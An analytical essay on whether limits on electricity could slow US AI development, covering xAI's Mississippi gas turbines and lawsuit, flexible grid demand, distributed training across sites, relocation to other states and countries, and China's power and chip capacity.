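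At the end of 2025, Epoch AI knew of no gigawatt data center that would run mainly on solar power. Two months earlier, its article on distributed training had said it knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation of any kind, since a plant that size needs major infrastructure such as a large gas pipeline. The article described on-site power as a stopgap that developers generally use until they get a grid connection. Some companies had announced much bigger plans. In 2025, Fermi America proposed an 11 GW private power complex near Amarillo, Texas, but most of it is still only a proposal. xAI provides the clearest evidence that a developer can get past a gigawatt.

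### xAI's turbines in Mississippi

xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its gas turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that these turbines would not need air permits. The regulator considered them mobile because each one sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. By April 2026 there were at least 27 of them, able to generate at least 495 MW. The NAACP, the civil rights organization that is suing xAI, says the company installed them between August and December 2025. A developer in the grid queue could not expect anything like 495 MW in five months.

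xAI then applied to make the plant permanent. On 10 March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 turbines to replace the 27, three weeks after a public hearing at which everyone who spoke opposed them, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The permit requires pollution controls that the temporary turbines did not need. The new turbines will generate 1.2 GW in total, as E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reported. With the usual overhead for its type of owner, Colossus 2 needs about 1.3 GW, so the plant could supply nearly all of it. A week before the vote, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had promised President Trump that the company would develop its own power as the primary source for every additional data center too.

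The company kept adding temporary turbines after it received the permit. It had 57 by June, up from 18 the previous summer, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). If the newer turbines were as large on average as the first 27, all 57 could generate about 1 GW. Dozens were still powering the expansion in September, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (2026).

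The NAACP sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, each year. The nearest homes are half a mile away. In May the NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls for them. It argued that the plant was not mobile because each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026).

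The state and federal governments supported xAI. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, told the court that the company was investing about $20 billion in the state. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*, a Pentagon official wrote that xAI's model had helped American forces choose and strike targets in the campaign against Iran, and that losing the data center's power would make it harder for the military to keep pace with adversaries. The Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, but the court refused on 19 October.

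On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She found that the state regulator had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but that this view did not bind the court. She also found that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules. The ruling lets the case continue but does not stop any turbines.

Fines alone would probably not deter a frontier developer from doing the same. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year for one continuous violation. A site with 495 MW of power can run about 2,500 GB200 racks, which cost about $7.6 billion, so a year of fines would equal about 0.6% of the price of the hardware. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to $1.2 billion a year, which would be significant even for xAI. An order to shut down the turbines would be much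 more serious, because the chips could not run until the company found other power.

xAI's speed depended on lenient officials as well as on available turbines. If Mississippi had required permits from the start, xAI could not lawfully have run the turbines until it had them, and a stricter state could have taken much longer to decide. But xAI could also choose which side of a state line to build on. Tennessee could not use its own air permits to stop a power plant in Mississippi, even though the plant's electricity went to a data center in Tennessee.

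### Whether money can solve the power problem

The xAI case fits a broader argument in Epoch AI's essay, which disputes the frequent warning from company leaders and commentators that China will win the AI race because it builds power plants faster than the United States. Epoch AI argues that US electricity supply stayed flat for decades largely because demand did. Real electricity prices hardly changed over 20 years, which suggests buyers were not competing for scarce power. Even 100 GW for AI by 2030 would be about 10% of the country's peak capacity. Supply would have to grow by 2 to 3% a year to provide it, a rate last seen around the 1980s.

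Epoch AI expects gas and solar to provide tens of gigawatts each, and flexible demand to free tens of gigawatts, possibly over 100 GW. Many of these options cost more than ordinary grid power, but AI chips cost about ten times as much as the power to run them, so a company that can afford the chips will pay extra for power. Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will probably add months, not years, to construction times.

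Electricity's share of the cost depends on how many years of use are counted. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what US industrial customers pay on average, four years of electricity for a GB200 rack would cost about 18% of the rack's price, or 54% if electricity prices tripled. Even then, a developer would lose more money by leaving the rack switched off, so Epoch AI's argument remains strong for a shortage that raises prices.

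On-site generation is a much weaker way around a deliberate power limit, because it depends on equipment, fuel and permission, and a government could restrict any of them. A company that can get a turbine by paying three times the usual price still cannot legally buy a permit that the government refuses to issue.

Gas supply is probably the easiest to restrict at a large site. A simple-cycle plant that turns 37% of the energy in its fuel into electricity needs about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day to generate 1 GW. Trucks could hardly deliver that much, so the developer has to build near a large pipeline or get a new one. New interstate pipelines need federal approval, and states generally oversee pipelines that stay within their borders. A site of 20 or 50 MW needs far less gas, so many existing pipelines could supply it.

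Turbine manufacturers are another possible point of control because there are few of them. If Congress gave it the authority, the federal government could require GE Vernova to fill orders from utilities and hospitals before those from AI developers. The other two large manufacturers, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, are based in Germany and Japan, so the government might also need import controls or help from allies. Developers could still buy used turbines or import a whole plant, which xAI has already done. Restricting large turbines would also increase demand for small engines and fuel cells, which come from other manufacturers.

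Every large gas plant already needs an air permit. As with the other existing permits, regulators could use it to slow AI only if a legislature added new grounds for refusal. Solar power with batteries would avoid most of these air rules, but a large installation would need land-use approval for a huge area.

A government could therefore close off on-site generation, but it would have to restrict power plants as well as grid connections. If it limited only the connections, Epoch AI's estimate of a delay of months rather than years seems about right. For example, if generating power on site made every new site open six months late, the developer's compute would always be six months behind where it would otherwise have been. Under the delay model used earlier, AI progress would fall behind by about two and a half to three months, and the gap would not widen as long as sites kept opening at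 the usual rate.

### Spare capacity outside peak hours

Flexible demand requires no new power plants because it uses capacity that is idle outside peak hours. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Rethinking Load Growth* that average US demand is only about 53% of the peak. If new data centers used less electricity during peaks, existing power plants could supply many more of them.

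To estimate how many, Norris and colleagues at Duke University used hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that together serve 95% of the country's peak demand. They assumed each area could meet demand up to its highest recorded summer and winter peaks, but no higher. They then added the same new load to every hour and counted anything above the seasonal peak as electricity the new customers would have to do without. They kept raising the new load until this excess reached a chosen share of the electricity the new customers would use if they ran at full power all year.

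| Share of electricity given up | New load the grid could supply | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The 76 GW result assumes that new customers cut their electricity use by 0.25% over a year. In the study, the cuts are mostly partial and spread over about 85 hours, and the customers can keep at least half of their load running during 88% of those hours. People often misstate these terms. Epoch AI's article on distributed training, for example, described the cut as 22 hours of throttling, but 22 hours is the length of a complete shutdown that would save the same amount of electricity.

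These cuts would take very little computing time from a frontier developer. Even if all of a year's cuts fell within one 100-day training run, the run would lose the equivalent of 22 hours, or about 0.9% of its time. A data center with batteries or its own generators could avoid losing any computing time. On paper, 76 GW would more than cover the minimum of 50 GW that Anthropic expected US AI to need by 2028.

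The usable amount is probably smaller in practice. The study leaves out transmission, so a data center on a congested part of the grid might still have to wait for new lines. It also leaves out how long power plants take to start up and change their output. Norris and colleagues warn against concluding that the country can meet its needs without new plants and lines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* nevertheless cites the study as showing that about 100 GW could connect with no upgrades to power supply or delivery. The study can't support the claim about delivery because it didn't model transmission.

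Some of the study's assumptions make the estimate too low. For example, it did not count the reserves that grid operators keep above the highest demand they have seen. But spare capacity used by one customer is not available to another. PJM has the largest share of the 76 GW, about 13 GW, and in 2025 it was already short of the capacity it would need in future years. If ordinary demand grows or old plants close, less will be left for flexible data centers.

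Before the study appeared, Google had reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in places including Oregon, Nebraska and Taiwan. It has since agreed to flexible arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's essay. The startup Emerald AI has worked with Oracle and Nvidia on software that reduces a data center's power use on request, and EPRI has a project to demonstrate flexible data centers in real electricity markets. These efforts show that data centers can cut their demand, but none comes close to tens of gigawatts. Epoch AI itself says it is hard to know what would happen at nearly 100 GW.

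Flexibility has been harder to agree on when a grid operator requires it. In 2025 PJM proposed letting data centers avoid certain charges if they accepted power cuts in emergencies, and making the cuts compulsory if too few volunteered. Data center companies objected that existing customers faced no such obligation, and utilities argued that PJM lacked the authority. A year later FERC raised similar objections when it rejected most of PJM's plan for large users.

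Flexible demand helps only when the utility is short of capacity and wants to connect the customer. If a government refused the connection in order to slow AI, an offer to switch off for 85 hours a year would not remove its reason for refusing. The offer could, however, make the refusal harder to defend under existing law, because officials could no longer cite strain on the grid at peak times.

### Training one model across many sites

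A developer that can get only small amounts of power in each place could still use distributed training, in which distant data centers linked by fiber train one model together. In an October 2025 article, Epoch AI examined whether this could support a 10 GW training run, many times larger than any so far. It chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with about 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center next to each one, all connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber.

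In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens (words or parts of words) and calculate a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's parameters. Epoch AI considered a method called data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then combine their gradients and apply the same corrections, so the copies stay identical. The sites have to exchange data only once per batch.

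Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for any one token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the run needs about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which 10 GW of GB200 racks could complete in 100 days. Epoch AI limited the time the exchanges could add to 5% of the processing time.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
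|---|---|---|
| Number of batches | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per batch | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | about 5 seconds |
| Time allowed for synchronization | 5% of 5 seconds | 250 milliseconds |
| Delay in the fiber | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 24 milliseconds |
| Size of the gradient | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | about 1.15 petabits |
| Time to send it | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | about 190 milliseconds |
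| Total time for synchronization | 24 + 190 milliseconds | about 215 milliseconds |

Light travels through fiber so quickly that distance adds little delay. Most of the delay comes from the amount of data, so the links need very high capacity. Six petabits (6 million billion bits) per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic. Each link would need about 120 pairs of fibers.

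The network would still be cheap compared with the data centers. Laying fiber underground costs about $53,000 per km and the fiber itself about $6,700 per km, for a total of roughly $290 million. Switches at the 23 sites would cost another $120 million. Together, that $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, which doesn't include $150 billion for racks. The training run would take at most 5% longer, or 105 days instead of 100. The slowdown could be smaller, because a site can start sending part of the gradient while it calculates the rest.

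The least certain assumption is the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, more data barely improves the corrections. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated from published experiments, and the largest batches DeepSeek used for V3 had only 63 million. If the largest useful batch were a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, each batch would take about 1.2 seconds to process. Distributed training would still be feasible, but the same network would slow the run by up to 18%. Doubling the capacity of the links would cost about $150 million more and reduce the slowdown to about 10%.

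The same method can estimate the effect of a size cap. Suppose a law banned data centers of 50 MW or more, and a developer linked 20 sites just below that size to get about 1 GW. The sites could complete 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, about 50 times the number needed for most of the 2026 Claude models. If the model and the batches shrank in line with Epoch AI's assumptions, each batch would take about 8.5 seconds, and the links would need to carry only about 0.9 petabits per second. Even with 4,800 km of fiber, the network would cost about $280 million, or 3% of the roughly $9 billion needed to build the sites. Twenty small sites would probably cost more than one large one, but a frontier developer could afford the difference.

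Companies still prefer single large sites because splitting training across several adds work and risk. Long-distance links can fail, and engineers have to schedule work and save copies of the model across all the sites. The developer needs workers, materials and permits in many places, and permission to lay fiber across state lines. A new training method might also require much more communication between chips, and only chips at the same site could exchange that much data. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can power, and to distribute training only when they have no better option. Above 10 GW, it expects them to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

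Parts of the technique are already in use. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several data center buildings, which were probably close together. In May 2025 Nvidia tested the technique on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that a dedicated fiber network would link its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta for joint training. Developers publish little about where they train their models, so it is unclear how widely the technique is used in 2026.

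The growth of reinforcement learning makes it easier to spread work over several sites, since the sites can produce the answers a model learns from while exchanging much less data than data parallelism needs. Experiments are also easy to divide, because each small trial can run at a single site. A developer may therefore need to link distant sites only for its largest training runs.

### What this means for each kind of limit

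How well these responses work depends on how a government defines the limit, especially whether it counts only grid electricity or all the electricity a site uses.

| Response | Size cap on each site | Refusal to connect | Ceiling on total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site generation | Gets around a cap on grid power, but not one on all power | Replaces the grid if the developer can get gas, turbines and permits | Adds nothing if the ceiling counts on-site plants |
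| Flexible demand | Does not help if the cap applies to a site's highest draw | Helps only if the reason is a shortage of capacity | Does not raise the ceiling |
| Distributed training | Gets around the cap at modest cost | Helps if small connections remain available | Uses the permitted power more flexibly but adds none |

A size cap is the easiest of the three to avoid, because a developer can link several sites for any training run too large for one site. A legislature could prevent this by counting all the sites a company uses together, but the cap would then work like a ceiling on each company.

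A refusal to connect has more effect, because the developer then has to supply the missing electricity from its own power plant. xAI did this for a site of more than a gigawatt, but it had help from a state regulator and support from the federal government. Smaller companies may not get either, so a refusal would probably slow them more than it would slow the richest frontier developers.

A ceiling on total power that counted every source would still work against all three responses. Developers in the country could then increase their compute only by using more efficient chips or taking power from other users. It would also be the hardest limit to introduce, because it would require a new law and officials would have to measure electricity from private power plants as well as the grid.

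## Relocation to other states and countries

A developer that cannot get power at one site can look for another, in the next county or on another continent. How readily it moves depends on what it would lose by waiting. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, estimates that loss. Its financial model estimates the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries.

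### What a year of waiting costs

In the model, a 100 MW site in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Opening a year late reduces that value by about $550 million, or 5.5%. Doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks reduces it by $338 million. A site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month once it reaches full capacity, so a year's delay postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue. The site's value falls by much less than that because the owner still earns most of the money later and pays for the chips only near the end of construction.

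The owner's losses from higher electricity prices are proportional to the price increase, so each delay can be converted into the price increase that would cost the owner the same amount. The losses in the table come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the equivalent price increases in the last column are calculated from those losses.

| Delay | Loss in lifetime value | Equivalent rise in the price of electricity |
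|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | 40% |
| 6 months | $353 million | 80% |
| 1 year | $543 million | 123% |
| 18 months | $877 million | 199% |

A company facing an 18-month wait would therefore do about as well paying triple for power at a site that was ready on time. But few sites are ready on time, and a developer that moves has to find land, apply for new permits and write off what it spent at the first site. Suppose a county pauses construction on a project for a year, and starting again elsewhere would delay it by six months. Moving would then save about $190 million, minus the write-off. If moving also delayed the project by a year, the developer would gain nothing by leaving.

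A local refusal delays a project by roughly the length of the pause or the time needed to start again elsewhere, whichever is shorter. A six-month pause with a fixed end date will keep many projects where they are, while an indefinite ban will drive most of them out. Developers who have already applied for power in several places can start again quickly, so even a long local ban may delay them little.

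The model relies mostly on public data. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that 100 MW is no longer large enough for frontier training. Fewer locations can host a gigawatt site, so moving is harder. But a frontier developer also loses ground to rivals while it waits, so the model probably understates the harm from delay.

### Moves within the United States

Moving to another state is easier than moving abroad because chip rules and federal taxes are the same in every state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute much of America's building speed to developers' freedom to choose friendly states.

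AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says that a Memphis project moved across the state line after meeting local opposition, citing a January 2026 news report about xAI's plan for a $20 billion data center in Mississippi. This looks more like an expansion than a move, because xAI kept its Memphis data centers, and Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes three buildings spread across both sides of the line. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI may have put its gas turbines on the Mississippi side to get faster approval. Opponents in Memphis did not stop the company from growing, and they live close enough to breathe the pollution. AI Now Institute argues that the federal government can deal effectively with developers who turn to districts with weaker rules, and it calls for a temporary national moratorium.

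There is not yet a clear case of a developer leaving New York because of its pause on large data centers. *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, advised companies to consider whether they needed to change locations. Two companies have tried to stay. One of them, TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now builds AI data centers, wants to redevelop a former power plant in the town of Lansing. By the end of September, most of the town board was leaning towards a ban on data centers, according to *Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point* (2026). *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026) reported that the company then went to court, alleging that the town had mishandled its requests for public records and broken open-meeting rules.

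The other company, Vulcan (formerly Greenidge Generation), runs a bitcoin mine at a power plant on Seneca Lake. It has requested another 200 MW from the grid to turn the mine into a data center, according to *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026). The state's environmental agency would not say whether the pause applied to Vulcan.

TeraWulf also has a $19 billion deal in Kentucky, where Anthropic will lease a data center for 20 years. TeraWulf announced the deal about a week before New York's governor signed the order (Skibell 2026, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*), so the order cannot have caused it. But a company with sites in several states can keep growing without moving anything. If Lansing adopts its ban, for example, TeraWulf can still build for Anthropic in Kentucky.

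New York had so few very large sites that it was also unlikely to see many developers leave. Texas matters much more, and Beveridge & Diamond mention a moratorium there from 3 August, pending a state audit. If several big states closed to new sites at once, developers would need longer to start again elsewhere, so local refusals would begin to cause real delay. Under a national limit, developers could relocate only abroad.

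### Singapore and Johor

The best-known case of data centers relocating across a border is in Southeast Asia. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when they used about 7% of its electricity. It resumed approvals in January 2022, but allowed only about 80 MW in its first selection round, in 2023.

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had roughly 10 MW of data centers in 2021. By 2024 the total was about 1.6 GW, but most of that was still under construction or only planned. Singapore's pause can explain only part of this boom, although many people describe it as a spillover from Singapore.

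Singapore had approved about 770 MW of data centers on industrial land over roughly five years, or about 150 MW a year. At that rate, a three-year pause would have displaced about 450 MW, or 28% of Johor's 2024 total. Including the years of strict limits after the pause, the shortfall by 2024 would be about 690 MW, or 43%. Both figures assume that every displaced project went to Johor, but some surely went to Indonesia, Japan or elsewhere. Singapore might have approved more during the AI boom, but it is a small island with a peak electricity demand of only about 8 GW.

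More than half of Johor's growth therefore probably had other causes. Land and power were cheap, and Malaysia offered data centers faster grid connections. Demand for AI computing surged worldwide after 2022, and Chinese companies wanted places outside China where they could use American chips. Johor has since become more selective. In 2024 it turned down nearly a third of data center applications, partly to protect its water and power supplies.

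Johor suited companies that wanted to stay near customers in Singapore. Training a frontier model does not require nearby customers, so a developer could do it much farther away.

### Countries that could host frontier sites

Relocation abroad would seriously threaten a US limit on electricity mainly if the US government allowed it, because the best AI chips are American designs and the government restricts their export. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had to agree to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers before it could get Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A US government that limited power at home could also refuse export licenses, as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill proposes for countries without comparable safeguards.

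Even if Washington allowed it, the size of foreign grids would limit how much could move. The table compares several places with the 21 GW of data centers that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2026. Running them all nonstop would take about 184 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 184 million megawatt-hours, a year.

| Place | Electricity generated in 2023 | Share needed to run 21 GW | Time from approval to first operation |
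|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 TWh | 4% | 24 months |
| Gulf states | just over 800 TWh | 23% | 22 months in the UAE, before the war |
| Canada | about 620 TWh | 30% | 2 to 3 years |
| Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark | about 430 TWh | 43% | 2 to 3 years in Finland |
| Malaysia | about 190 TWh | 97% | no estimate |

The building times come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues and leave out early planning and land permits. These times suggest that moving abroad would do little to offset a short limit. A developer that won approval in Finland on the day a one-year US freeze began would open its site a year or more after the freeze ended. Only foreign sites already under construction could help during the freeze. A five-year limit would give developers time to build abroad on a large scale.

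In the model, a one-year delay to US projects drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. That ranking applies to one more 100 MW site, so it does not mean that Finland could host 20 GW.

Canada and the Nordic countries offer hydroelectric or wind power, a cool climate and close ties with the United States. Finland processes several permits simultaneously, but its power lines are also congested. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers appear to have less computing power combined than Amazon's New Carlisle site, so the region would start with relatively little capacity. Close allies would also be easier for the United States to bring into a joint limit than most other countries.

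Malaysia has a smaller grid, and American officials worry about its role in chip smuggling. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* names it and Singapore as the main routes for American chips smuggled into China. Tighter export rules could stop data center growth in Johor even if it had plenty of electricity. India generates about 1,900 TWh a year and has promised foreign data center operators a 20-year tax holiday, but building there can be slow. The American company Colt took six years to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai after buying the land, while the first 147 MW at OpenAI's Abilene site had power in 13 months.

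### The Gulf after the Iran war

The UAE had the most ambitious plan outside the United States and China, a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Its capacity would equal a sixth of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus, at full size, could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. State-owned utilities can give such projects priority, which helps explain why the UAE builds fastest in the Carnegie model.

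The war that began in February 2026 made the location much less attractive. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In an April video, Iran's armed forces named the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, as a possible target. Reuters reported in September that officials now plan to spread most of the project across the country and may put some of it underground. The first phase, a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion, was expected to continue near its original site, with 200 MW due to open in 2026. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

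Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled two scenarios for the war's effects. If the war delays construction by six months, adds 10% to building costs and requires insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year, a UAE site becomes worth 1.7% less than an American one. With a one-year delay, 20% higher building costs and 1% insurance, the gap grows to 7.8%, and the UAE falls to sixth place.

Those insurance rates may be too low. The same paper quotes an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to 5% of the insured value. Epoch AI puts the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, or about $3.8 billion per 100 MW of IT power. Insuring the full value of 100 MW at 5% would cost $190 million a year, so three years of premiums would cost more than a one-year delay in the United States. Owners might insure only part of a site, and premiums could fall if peace lasts.

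Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that the strikes did not end the region's ambitions. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) doubts that the Gulf was ever going to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, noting that the region has only about 2% of the world's economic output and that electricity costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Companies may have planned sites there partly to win over Gulf investors. The Gulf could probably supply a few gigawatts to a developer shut out by a US limit, but at considerable risk.

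### Data centers in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the shortage of land and grid connections by putting data centers in space, where solar panels can stay in sunlight almost all the time. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. The same month, Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing, and merged with xAI soon afterwards.

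Data centers in orbit are physically possible, but the equipment would be enormous. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, and good panels turn less than a third of that into electricity, so 1 GW needs around 3 square kilometers of panels. The satellites also have to radiate their heat into space, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A radiator near room temperature sheds less than a kilowatt per square meter, even using both sides, so 1 GW also needs more than a square kilometer of radiators. Google's researchers estimated that orbital power could compete on cost with power on the ground if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s.

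Putting data centers in orbit is therefore not a realistic way around a power limit in the next few years. It also would not put a company beyond its government's reach. An American operator needs licenses to launch satellites and use radio frequencies, and a government serious about slowing AI could refuse them.

### China's electricity and its chips

The most common objection to a US limit is that China would keep developing AI. China generated about 9,500 TWh in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States, and its government can override local opposition to new power plants. China is short of chips, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues believe it has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make.

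Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's large AI sites, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* with Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2.

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, in H100 equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Compute per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
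| Cost per H100 equivalent | about $79,000 | about $32,000 |

Each megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much compute as a megawatt at Horinger. To match the American site with Horinger's hardware, China would need about 2.3 GW and nearly 14 times as many chips. It could easily supply the power but not the chips. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. By then Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is due to have about 3.7 million, according to Epoch AI, so the gap between the largest sites is likely to widen.

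Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output will equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei's entire 2026 production would not fill xAI's Colossus 2 data center. Huawei's production is limited mainly by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data. US export controls also keep China from buying the machines needed to make the most advanced processors. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

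Chinese AI is far from being limited by electricity. At Horinger's efficiency, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 GW of IT power, or about 0.2% of China's average generation.

### Would a US-only limit hand over the lead?

People who accept all these figures still disagree about how far ahead the United States is. Astral Codex Ten estimates that America has about ten times as much total compute as China, and equates that to a lead of one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written to defend the group's scenario of AI development, puts China only three to six months behind through 2028.

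Under the delay model used earlier, a one-year freeze on electricity sets the leading developer back 3.5 to 4.5 months. If Chinese companies kept their usual pace, the freeze would erase most or all of a three-to-six-month lead over them. A lead of one to two years would shrink by about 15% to 40%.

The estimates differ partly because a country's total compute is a poor measure of what any one developer has. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, but the American chips are spread across many rival companies. In the group's scenario, the Chinese government pools 10% of the world's total in one project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%.

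How fast China could catch up depends heavily on how quickly Huawei's output grows. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts sales from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents. Applying the 2024 shares gives the United States 15 million and China 3 million. If American compute froze at that level and Huawei kept making 880,000 H100 equivalents a year, China would need almost 14 years to close the gap. If Huawei doubled its output every year, China would need a little under four.

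A single national project could catch up with the leading American company much sooner. If it had 10% of the 20 million, it would start with 2 million, compared with the company's 3 or 4 million. If it also received all of Huawei's output at the 2026 level, it would catch up in about 14 to 27 months. The American company could respond by buying or renting chips from others. A freeze that began now would also start from a wider gap, because Nvidia's 2026 output exceeds everything sold through 2025.

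Chip scarcity also does less to protect the American lead because not every frontier model needs a huge training run. At 30% of its peak speed, Horinger could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days. Most of the 2026 Claude models needed fewer operations than that. The run would probably take longer in practice because Huawei's software is less mature. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from Tech Buzz China, examines. A shortage of chips mainly limits how many experiments Chinese researchers can run and how many customers their companies can serve.

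But Chinese developers also learn from American ones. AI Futures Project argues that new methods spread quickly between companies and countries through published papers, hiring and espionage. If American researchers found fewer methods during a freeze, Chinese developers would have fewer to copy, and their progress would slow somewhat too, especially as they approached the frontier.

Chip exports to China could matter more than a one-year limit on electricity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, so three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output. Chinese companies can also rent American chips over the internet. About 9 million of the 20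 million H100 equivalents sold through 2025 were available to rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented chips unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

Astral Codex Ten uses America's tenfold advantage in compute to argue that safety rules would not make it lose the race, but the rules it discusses add 1 or 2% to the cost of training. A power freeze is a much heavier burden. If China's compute grew at the recent world rate of 2.6-fold a year while America's did not grow, a tenfold advantage would fall below fourfold in one year. Chip controls make that growth rate unlikely for China.

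The length of the limit therefore matters most. With strict chip controls, a one-year freeze would narrow the American lead and erase it only if the lead is as short as AI Futures Project believes. A limit lasting into the 2030s would be far more dangerous for the United States. AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if export controls remain leaky, or in the late 2030s if Washington enforces them well. A contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on LessWrong, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, partly because American developers, unlike Chinese ones, will run short of power.

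### What a joint limit would require

Many people who want AI to slow down also want China to slow down. Astral Codex Ten quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for an international pause enforced by treaty. AI Futures Project would also prefer an agreement to a race.

The US and Chinese governments would control most of what such a treaty has to cover, because their countries have about 90% of advanced AI chips, by AI Futures Project's estimate. The group cites *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses a dataset of more than 500 systems, in support of its breakdown by country. The European Union has less than 5% of high-performance AI compute. The remaining countries would matter more over time, since companies could build there. The United States could restrain most of them by controlling chip exports if it had the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands,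 which make the chips, the memory or the manufacturing equipment.

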